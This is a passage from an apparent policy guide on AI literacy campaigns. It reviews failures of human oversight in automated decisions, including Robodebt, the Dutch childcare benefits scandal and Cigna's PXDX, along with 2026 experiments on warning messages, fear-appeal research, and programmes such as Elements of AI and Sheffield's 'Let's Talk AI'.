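Green's second objection is that the promise of a human check makes a poor system look acceptable. Without that promise, the agency would have to defend the system itself. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score but not base a prison sentence on it. There is no reason to show judges the score if it never changes a sentence, and if it does change some, their discretion doesn't remove the court's doubts about the score's quality.

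A human check also gives the agency somebody to blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest a Black man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and denied that the technology had failed, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had chosen to use the technology.

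One reply is that better design can make human review work, for example by having a caseworker record her own view of a claim before she sees the score. Green considers this promising, though it takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save. Explanations of the software's advice are a less certain remedy. Green cites experiments in which they made people trust wrong advice more, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, does support explanations of how fair the system is.

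Training probably helps too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI support when they also get AI literacy training. According to Green, training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

Green would keep human oversight and allow some algorithms, but for high-stakes decisions he would require an agency to show in advance that the system is suitable and that people make better decisions when they use it. The agency would publish its evidence and could start using the system only after public review and approval. The Swedish screening trial is the kind of evidence he has in mind, but a small council can't run a trial that large, and its caseworkers would keep making mistakes while it waited for results. The council could instead rely on a national test and try the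 system on a few hundred of its own old cases.

Much of Green's evidence concerns whether people can improve on a prediction. A caseworker who is bad at that may still notice that the claimant has enclosed a receipt that was missing from the software's data. That is a good reason to keep human review, provided the caseworker reads what the claimant sent.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

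NL Times (2020) reported that from 2012 the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of childcare costs. It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and demanded back money it had already paid. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the narrower role of the software, a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications, but the system didn't show them what had caused the scores.

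Both the software and the officials did harm. Amnesty concluded that racial profiling was part of the model's design, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the authorities considered dual nationality a risk factor. But officials also treated mistakes on forms as fraud and demanded thousands of euros from families without explaining why, though the risk scores didn't require them to do either.

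*Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) records that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part. A second parliamentary inquiry in 2024 described those in power as blind to people and to justice, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

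The second inquiry put the number of parents wrongly accused in the tens of thousands, but the exact number is disputed. NL Times (2026) reported in June that about 20,000 parents may have received compensation they weren't entitled to. The ministry replied that it couldn't reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. A campaign should therefore not use the number of people compensated as the number of victims.

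### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, not machine learning. For years, the Australian welfare department had compared the income people declared with their tax records. When the two differed, an officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

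In 2015 the government approved a plan to automate most of this work. The software took a person's income for a longer period, often a year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June. The software would assign her A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight she earned nothing.

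Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention it. Officials also required people to disprove debts themselves, sometimes for periods five years earlier, and left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. In September 2016 they increased the number of letters to 20,000 a week. One employee complained that staff couldn't check the system's results against evidence people had already provided, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had received debts based on averages.

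Some people did get a proper human review. An appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but continued to use averages for everyone else.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser found that the method had no legal basis. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. It cleared four other people. In June 2026 a court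 approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

A later Australian case shows how a legal right to human judgement can exist only on paper. A 2022 law required a person to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling their payments. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that a computer system still cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The department had never put the new discretion into practice. It took ten months to pause cancellations after outside lawyers first alerted it to the error, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. Anybody who told jobseekers during those two years that a person would decide was misinforming them, even though the law required it.

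### Cigna's bulk refusals

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it for medical reasons. Cigna, a large American health insurer, developed its review system more than a decade ago. It made a list of tests and the illnesses for which it considered each one acceptable, and its software, PXDX, flagged claims that didn't match the list. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

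In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor signed 121,000 of the refusals.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had correctly shown that one patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a doctor and knew how to argue his case. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of 300,000 refusals unchallenged.

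Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment of routine claims. It also said that patients had already been tested, so nobody went without care. One of the reporters, Maya Miller, told PBS that the software does approve some claims automatically, but that the investigation was about those it refused.

The evidence comes from internal documents and former employees, not from an official inquiry like those in the Netherlands and Australia. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's results would have difficulty complying with state law. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued the company in California over the lack of individual review.

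### What to ask about human review

A campaign should find out how an office reviews decisions before telling the public that a person makes them. Citizens and journalists can also ask the office how it reviews decisions, if necessary through a freedom of information request.

| Question | What to ask for | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer see the evidence? | A picture of the reviewer's screen, without personal data | It shows only a name and a score |
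| Does she have time to read it? | The number of files each reviewer handles in a day | 200, with a target of 250 |
| Can she overrule the system? | The written rule, and who else must agree | She can only report a problem to the supplier |
| How often does she overrule it? | The number of reviews and changed results each year | Nobody counts them |

An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes a system that calculates support packages for older Australians. A person assesses each applicant and enters the data, but can't change the result. An official could still truthfully say that a human assesses every applicant.

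The rate at which reviewers overrule a system is hard to interpret without knowing the system's error rate. The benefits office's fraud score flags 650 people a year, 490 of them honest, so a perfect reviewer would overrule it in about 75% of cases. If the caseworkers overrule it in 2% of cases, they clear 13 people, and at least 477 honest claimants remain under suspicion. But if a system's flags are right 99 times in 100, an overruling rate of 1% could be appropriate.

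A very high override rate may mean that careful reviewers are correcting a bad system, in which case Green thinks the office should improve the software or stop using it. But it may also mean that reviewers are rejecting good advice. Green cites American judges who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so kept more people in jail. A journalist should therefore ask who benefited from the reviewers' changes.

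Even if reviewers overturn decisions as often as the system gets them wrong, they may not be overturning the right ones. If the caseworkers cleared 490 of the 650 people at random, they would on average clear about 121 of the 160 fraudsters and leave about 121 honest people under suspicion.

An office can test how well its caseworkers catch mistakes by adding old cases with known answers to their review queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Suppose it plants 50 wrong flags and the caseworkers catch ten. A campaign could then tell claimants that a person checks every flag, as long as it also tells them that caseworkers missed four out of five mistakes in the test.

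## Which messages work: the experiments

Suppose a campaign tells a benefit claimant that caseworkers missed four out of five planted mistakes in a test. She may send in her payslips early to protect herself, or she may decide that an appeal is pointless and do nothing. Both reactions make sense, and an organiser can't tell from the message which will be more common.

Experiments can test which messages work. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different message and compare what the groups then say or do. The groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference too large to be a coincidence probably comes from the message. In 2026, researchers published several such experiments about AI. All of these experiments recruited Americans through online panels and measured the result in the same session, so they can't show how long any effect lasts.

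### Less trust, but no more confidence

Popular chatbots carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the text box. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this line with a much more thorough warning about using chatbots for health information. They assigned 500 adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual line, in a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Two of these groups read about the risks of language models in general, and two about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read cards on how the models produce text.

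All participants then looked at the same five scripted conversations, about pre-diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and afterwards rated their trust in AI for health information on a five-point scale. The average was 3.13 among people who had seen only the usual line and 2.73 among those who had read the cards.

Researchers often report such a difference as an effect size called d:

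d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, was about 0.9, and trust fell by a little under half of that (d = −0.45). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 67% of the people who saw only the usual line trusted AI more than the average card reader did, compared with 50% if the cards had made no difference. The cards clearly lowered trust on average, but many card readers still trusted AI more than many people who had never seen a card.

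Zhou and colleagues also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.97 out of 5 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People learned from the cards that chatbots were riskier than they had thought, but apparently not which questions they could still safely ask.

The effect was not the same for people who knew more and less about AI. The researchers measured this knowledge with two questions, one about how a language model produces text and one about how to treat the information it gives. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least trusted AI most and were the most certain that they could judge when to use it. The cards lowered this group's trust the most, which brought it closer to that of better-informed people. But only the better-informed became more confident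 in their decisions, and people who said they don't enjoy demanding thinking became less confident.

These comparisons between kinds of people were exploratory, and two questions are a crude test of knowledge, so a campaign shouldn't rely on the exact pattern. The pattern still suggests that an organiser should test a message on people who know little about AI, because colleagues may find it much more useful than the public does. A loss of confidence isn't always bad, because the confidence may have been misplaced.

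The effect also depended on what people wanted from the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt using a chatbot and using ordinary web search for each of five purposes. The table shows how much the cards changed people's preference for the chatbot over search.

| Purpose | Change in preference for the chatbot (d) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with an impairment or illness | −0.30 | Unlikely |
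| Medical questions | −0.29 | Unlikely |
| Mental health support | −0.25 | Possibly |
| Healthy habits | −0.11 | Yes |
| Company when lonely | −0.07 | Yes |

For company, people preferred the chatbot to web search whether or not they had read the cards. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she is lonely may not care much whether its facts are right, so a campaign about that kind of use probably needs a different message.

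Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about the same technology's general risks (d = −0.26). Both versions used health conversations as examples, so the difference must come from which risks the cards described and how they described them. Explaining how the models work had no significant effect on trust or confidence, although the results don't rule out a small effect on trust.

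In their written comments, some participants said they had known that chatbots make mistakes but not how convincing the mistakes could look. Others drew the wrong lesson, including one who took a card about privacy to mean that AI could look up a real patient's medical records. Another participant objected that the example replies were "substantially worse" than any they had seen, so a bad example can make the whole message less credible. Many participants concluded that they should be careful and check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

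Every group in the experiment saw some kind of warning, so the results can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" works better than no warning. The researchers also measured trust and confidence, but not whether people accepted good answers and rejected bad ones. People who trust AI less may reject good answers as well as bad ones, so an organiser who reports that a leaflet "reduced trust in AI by 0.4 points" hasn't yet shown that it helped anyone.

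### A warning about persuasion

A chatbot can mislead people without making a factual error, for example by giving only the arguments for one side. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested whether a few sentences of warning could protect people from this. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political question, talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to change that opinion, and then gave their opinion again.

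The first experiment had 1,992 participants and was about housing policy. The second had 1,216, and each discussed one of 15 questions on subjects such as the minimum wage, gun sales or the death penalty. The chatbot normally argued against the participant's starting position, and the conversation had to last at least three exchanges.

Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that chatbots can sound confident even when their answers are inaccurate or one-sided, sometimes make honest mistakes, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may select information to favour one side. In the second experiment, a third group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

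The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. Without a warning, people moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The average reduction in points was only about 2, which is less than half of 8 because the chatbot's influence varied widely between topics and the two calculations weight the topics differently. A campaign that quotes the percentage should also give the reduction in points, since "half as persuasive" sounds larger than a shift of two points out of 100.

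General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance, and the data make a fall of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, trust in AI for health information fell by the equivalent of 10 points out of 100. A warning about one particular danger may protect people without making them distrust everything else, but the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the subject, the questions about trust and the amount of reading. Only an experiment with both kinds of warning could show which feature made the difference.

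Telling people which way the chatbot would argue worked no better than the general warning. This helps campaigns, which can't know what instructions someone has given a particular chatbot.

Participants read the warning just before they talked to the chatbot. A poster seen three weeks earlier may do much less, so the safest way to use this result is to place the warning where people are about to start a conversation, such as on the page of a voting advice service. The experiments also covered only political opinions. Orchinik and Rand point out that chatbots can also persuade people for good, for example by talking them out of conspiracy theories, but they didn't test whether the warning would weaken that too.

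### Playing the part of a model

A tutorial called LLMimic takes longer, about 15 minutes. Participants play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, then choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. The tutorial also includes examples of stereotypes and manipulation.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests the tutorial with 274 Americans. One group did the tutorial, and the other watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money without naming a particular cause, and the third helped book a hotel while favouring certain "featured" ones. No real money changed hands, but the researchers asked people to act as if it did.

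The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial. Odds are the number of people who gave in divided by the number who didn't, so a 42% drop in the odds means a smaller drop in the share of people who give in. Without the tutorial, 32.4% of those who met the chatbot with no cause agreed to pay, which is odds of 0.48 to 1. If those odds fell by 42%, to 0.28 to 1, about 22% would agree to pay. The estimate is uncertain, because the data are compatible with any reduction in the odds between 4% and 65%.

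Resistance rose in all three situations, including the request from a genuine charity, though the study was too small to give a reliable figure for each. A campaign that makes people harder to cheat may also make them harder to reach with honest advice. Fan and colleagues see some signs that people learned to tell the difference. Those who did the tutorial and still agreed to pay gave more to the charity on average, and less to the chatbot without a cause, than people who had watched the video. But the groups were small and the payments were imaginary.

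Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among people who did the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 among people who watched the video. The two falls did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that playing the part of a model, as people did in the tutorial, lowers trust. Trust may have fallen because both presentations mentioned the limits of AI, as Fan and colleagues suggest, or because people were thinking about the question for the second time.

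People who did the tutorial also rated their own AI literacy higher, but neither this rating nor their trust in AI explained their resistance to persuasion. A campaign meant to help people resist fraudulent chatbots should therefore test that resistance directly rather than infer it from scores on a literacy questionnaire.

The video and the tutorial differed in content as well as format, so the experiment can't show whether the role-play, the examples of manipulation or the active exercises produced the result. The tutorial looks promising for a library or school that has people's attention for 15 minutes. A campaign with ten seconds of attention would do better to start from Orchinik and Rand's warning, because it is short and the evidence for it is stronger.

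### Human-like wording and frightening content

Critics often object when journalists and companies describe AI in human terms, such as "the model thinks", because they worry that readers will overestimate what the software can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by editing articles about language models and recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. One version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Each participant read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after.

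The researchers analysed answers from 815 people, of whom 718 read one of these edited packets. The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. On 12 of the 13 measures, the results favoured human-like wording making no difference, and the result on the other was inconclusive.

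The other 97 people read a packet that the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI with nuclear weapons. After reading it, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37.

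Hou and colleagues used this packet mainly to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. They compared readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. The questions about safety testing were different before and after, so part of the change in those answers may come from the questions themselves, but the single question about society was the same both times. Readers' views on losing control of AI didn't clearly change, and their expectations about jobs seemed to stay the same, so a frightening text evidently doesn't make people more worried about everything.

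Message writers can conclude that a text's content deserves more attention than its verbs. Replacing "the AI decides" with "the system produces a score" may still be worthwhile because it is more accurate, but it is unlikely to change readers' opinions in a single reading. Hou and colleagues point out that effects too small for this experiment to detect could still build up over years of news coverage.

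A public event at Harvard in March 2026 provides weaker evidence, although it took place outside the laboratory. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on the danger of human extinction from advanced AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event with the same questions, and report the answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

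The survey asked for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely without outside interference. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose between broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 gave a higher probability at the end, 6 a lower one and 54 the same.

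Newcomers changed their answers the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher figure afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower figure and none gave a higher one, but these numbers are too small to interpret. People also became more confident in their answers.

The roughly 180 people who attended had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Half of the audience did not answer both surveys, and those who did may have been the most interested. There was also no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home or heard a different talk. Some people may have given the answers they thought were expected of them, as Kestin and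 Soares acknowledge. Statistical tests can't rule this out, even if they show that the rise was unlikely to be due to chance.

The survey also can't show whether the audience ended up better informed, because nobody knows the true probability. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% in answer to a similar question without the assumption about outside interference, but AI has advanced a great deal since. People who share Soares's view will think the newcomers were catching up with the arguments, while sceptics will think they were adopting the main speaker's opinion. Either way, the event shows that people new to a subject are easily moved, which is a reason for a neutral campaign to give them the best arguments on both sides.

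### What older research says about fear

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were testing messages that frighten people about smoking, HIV or bad driving. The leading theory holds that people who feel threatened deal with the danger if they believe they can do something effective about it, and otherwise deal with their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or playing it down. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives a recent account of the theory.

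In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen combined the results of many studies. They found that strong fear messages changed behaviour most when they also gave people good reason to think they could avert the danger, and that fear could also produce avoidance.

A much larger analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), found better results for fear messages. It combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in total. The average effect of a fear message on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, about two thirds the size of the fall in trust that Zhou and colleagues measured. The analysis found no circumstances in which fear messages reliably backfired. They worked better if they said that people could take the recommended action or that it would help, and if they asked for something people need do only once. More fear helped only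 up to a point, and high doses did no better than moderate ones in studies that compared the two.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated two kinds of encouragement that earlier analyses had often combined. One tells people that the recommended action works (for example, that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus). The other tells them that they can do it (for example, that it is easy to log out and choose a strong password). Across 158 comparisons, fear messages had an effect of d = 0.35 when they said that the action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they could do it made no measurable difference.

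That second result is less secure, because only one of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed varied the message about people's own ability separately from the message about whether the action works. Bigsby and Albarracín also counted step-by-step instructions as messages about ability. It would be a mistake to leave out instructions that people need, such as where to find the official deadline, just because this analysis found no extra benefit on average.

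Researchers and institutions have disagreed for decades about whether fear is a good tool, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The CDC, the American public health agency, favours fear messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* presents the critics' case that building people's confidence in the recommended action protects health better than frightening them does. On this view, fear works only when people feel both at risk and able to respond, which is rare.

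Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Many studies measure people's intentions, which are easier to change than their behaviour. Of the 54 articles covered in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw a flipchart without the message.

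Both sides nevertheless agree that a warning should come with an effective response. Such a response is harder to provide for AI than for most health risks. Zhou and colleagues observe that a warning about smoking implies that you should quit, but a warning about chatbots doesn't imply that you should stop using them. The right response depends on the question somebody is asking the chatbot, so a campaign has to explain what to do.

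The action a campaign recommends must also work, so the campaign shouldn't promise claimants that a careless human review will correct a mistake. It could tell them to enclose their payslips and ask the reviewer to confirm in writing that somebody read them, provided the office's own records show that such requests help. Admitting doubts about a remedy may do less damage than organisers fear. In the few studies that tested this, messages that admitted doubts weren't significantly less effective than messages that said nothing about whether the remedy works, though Bigsby and Albarracín had only 17 comparisons.

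Individuals have no equivalent of a vaccine against dangers such as loss of control over advanced AI. They can vote, write to a representative or take part in a citizens' assembly, but nobody can promise that this will avert the danger. The research on fear therefore does not clearly support frightening the public about extinction, even if the fear is justified, but it also gives no reason to conceal the risk.

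### Rewriting "AI can make mistakes"

The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true, but it doesn't specify which mistakes matter or what the reader should do about them. When it appears beneath every answer, readers can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

For people who ask a chatbot about the deadline for a rent claim, a campaign could write this instead:

> Did a chatbot tell you when your rent claim is due? It can sound just as certain when the date is wrong. The official deadline is on the benefits office's website, so you can check the date there before you rely on it. A chatbot can still help you write your covering letter.

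Each change has a reason, but the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Change | Evidence for it | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| It names one task. | Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, according to Zhou and colleagues. | Whether this holds for benefits, and whether people then make better decisions |
| It says that wrong answers sound confident. | Orchinik and Rand included this point in a warning that worked against persuasion. Some of Zhou's participants had not realised how convincing errors can be. | The effect of this sentence by itself |
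| It gives one thing to do. | Zhou's participants wanted to be careful but rarely said how. | Whether people will do it |
| It says that the check works. | Fear messages had about twice the effect when they said so, according to Bigsby and Albarracín. | Whether this applies to a calm message about AI, since most of the studies were about health |
| It doesn't explain how chatbots work. | Such explanations had no significant effect in Zhou's experiment. | Whether a shorter and plainer explanation would help |
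| It doesn't try to frighten anybody. | High fear worked no better than moderate fear, according to Tannenbaum and colleagues. | Whether some alarm would work better than none |
| It mentions a good use. | None yet | Whether this prevents general distrust of chatbots |

The new message is about six times as long as a slogan and covers only one situation. A campaign would need other versions for topics such as drug doses and tax questions, and would have to choose the few that matter most to its audience. The benefits office must also keep its website correct, because the message sends everyone there.

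A message about elections should warn people that a chatbot may try to persuade them, rather than that it may give wrong dates. It could say: "Somebody may have told this chatbot to change your mind. It may give you only one side, so look up the other side before you decide." This warning keeps the gist of Orchinik and Rand's, but its simpler words make clear that a person gives the chatbot its instructions. Nobody has tested the shorter wording or the advice to look up the other side.

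Another idea is to let people make a harmless mistake with AI before they make a serious one. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that people learn more from being fooled by AI than from hearing that it can fool them. He teaches students to decide whether to accept an answer, verify it or take the question to an expert. He draws on misinformation research, including an experiment in which 90-second YouTube videos helped viewers recognise manipulation at a cost of about five cents per view. He says that nobody has tested the approach for AI. A campaign website could try it by showing two deadlines from a chatbot, asking visitors to pick the correct one and then linking to the official page.

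An organiser can test the new message before printing it. The simplest way is to randomly assign people to see the old line, the new message or no message, and then have them use a chatbot to find a deadline. The chatbot should give the wrong date in half of the cases. The main measure is how many people check the official page, which is better evidence than what they say about their trust in AI. If 30% check after reading the old line, about 350 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% with the new message.

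The test should also include the covering letter. If people who read the new message stop using the chatbot for the letter too, the organiser should revise the message.

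## Choosing who speaks and reaching those who need it

Readers will judge even a message that passes such a test partly by who sends it. If the benefits office tells claimants that its fraud score is reliable, they have good reason to be wary, because the office chose the system and would have to answer for its mistakes. A university that had tested the score would be easier to believe, but it can't reach claimants by putting a leaflet in every letter the office sends them.

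### Four kinds of sponsor

Governments can reach almost everybody and explain the law with authority. But many also want people to use AI because they hope it will bring growth and cheaper public services, and they run some of the systems that a campaign should describe. An official leaflet may therefore leave out how often the government's own software goes wrong, or whether the government needed it.

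AI companies know the most about how their products fail. They can also show a warning just before a conversation starts, which is when Orchinik and Rand's warning worked. But the courses these companies run bring them customers, so they are unlikely to teach people when to do without the product. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia argue in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power* that Britain came to rely on company courses because it had no credible national alternative.

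Universities and civil society groups have less to sell, though they gain grants and influence. Those that study the harms of AI may say little about what it does well. Advocacy groups gain members, donations and perhaps a new law, and tend to leave out the drawbacks of what they propose.

None of the four can count on much trust. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) subtracts the share of Americans who don't trust an institution to use AI responsibly from the share who do. Schools and universities score −3 percentage points, AI companies −14 and the federal government −28.

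| Sponsor | What it gains | What it tends to leave out | Net trust to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Growth, cheaper services, support for its policy | Errors in its own systems | −28 (federal), −22 (state and local) |
| AI companies | Customers and a good name | Reasons not to use the product | −14 |
| Universities and civil society | Grants and influence | Sometimes, what AI does well | −3 (schools and universities) |
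| Advocacy groups | Members, donations, a law | The costs of their demands | No comparable figure |

These figures are only a rough guide to who would be believed, because using AI responsibly isn't the same as telling the truth about it. A November 2025 survey of 1,501 Americans asked directly about trust in information. Government Technology reports that 31% trusted information from the US government, 37% trusted AI searches and 51% trusted local television.

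Americans prefer to get guidance on AI safety from university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full results of the Future of Life Institute's poll. One in five respondents trusted nobody. Edelman (2026), a public relations firm, found that even people it classes as "insular" (roughly, wary of those unlike themselves) trust scientists (74%) and teachers (70%) far more than government leaders (43%).

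Polls disagree about whether people trust chatbots more than politicians. CleanTechnica's *study suggests people trust ai more that government and social media* (2026) describes a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project in which 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. But in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), respondents favoured Congress over AI by 45% to 24%. The samples and questions differed, so organisers shouldn't quote either result as the general view. Respondents in both surveys trusted doctors more than AI, so a doctor's surgery is a good place for a leaflet about medical chatbots.

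The best messenger also depends on the audience. In the Washington AI Network poll, 34% of respondents said they would trust their member of Congress's judgement more on AI regulation, 26% chose the head of an AI company and 40% weren't sure. Daily AI users preferred the company head by 44% to 34%. The network's sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. A warning from a company might therefore work best on the people who use its product most.

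Sponsors can divide the work. For the benefit claimant, a university could test the score and write the text, the office could pay for printing, and a local advice centre could hand out the leaflet. The leaflet should name all three, because readers who later discover a hidden sponsor may stop believing the rest of it.

### Finland's Elements of AI

The University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course, in 2018. Finland had adopted a national AI strategy the year before to keep its economy competitive. The founders' stated aim was to help people be "empowered, not threatened" by the technology.

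The Elements of AI course has six chapters, on what AI is, how it solves problems, where people use it, machine learning, neural networks and the impact of AI. It requires no advanced mathematics but takes 30 to 60 hours. Aschemann reports in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that more than two million people from over 170 countries have registered, an unusually high number for a course of that length.

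In 2021, only 15.9% of those who enrolled completed the course, according to FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*. If that rate still held, two million registrations would mean about 318,000 completed courses. *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong* reports a higher rate for the Czech edition, with 11,498 certificates for 37,288 enrolments, or 31%.

About 2% of Finns, roughly 110,000 people, had completed the course by 2021. The organisers also wanted to train 1% of EU citizens, about 4.5 million people, but even worldwide registrations total less than half that. A long course can give a small part of the population a solid grounding, but it can't replace a mass campaign.

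### Sheffield's "Let's Talk AI"

Susan Oman, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, leads a campaign that asks for a few minutes of people's time. It uses webtoons, comics read by scrolling down a phone screen, to tell stories about AI. The first three are about AI in the media, in everyday life and in schools. The campaign also uses bus stops, libraries, radio, social media and leaflets through the door.

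Margaret Colling, a retired librarian from Morecambe Bay, pushed to use bus stops because people have time to read while they wait. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the team held workshops in Plymouth, Sheffield and the Morecambe Bay area to ask people what they wanted to know and how they wanted to find out. They wanted characters and stories they could identify with, not webinars or reports. Some participants became characters in the comics.

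A research council's AI skills award pays for the pilot, which builds on an earlier £1 million research project. The University of Sheffield's *Let's Talk AI launches* doesn't give the pilot's own budget or how many people it has reached, so nobody can yet compare its cost with that of a course. Oman and Colling want the government to fund a national version, but the government should first find out whether people who wait at those bus stops remember anything they read there.

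### Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative

Canada's programme is newer and much larger. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of the country's three national AI institutes, runs it with the federal government. It offers separate courses for students, teachers and the general public. HCAMag's *Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) reports that the partnership is worth C$13 million and should reach over 50,000 schoolteachers and as many as a million college and university students. That would be about C$12 per learner.

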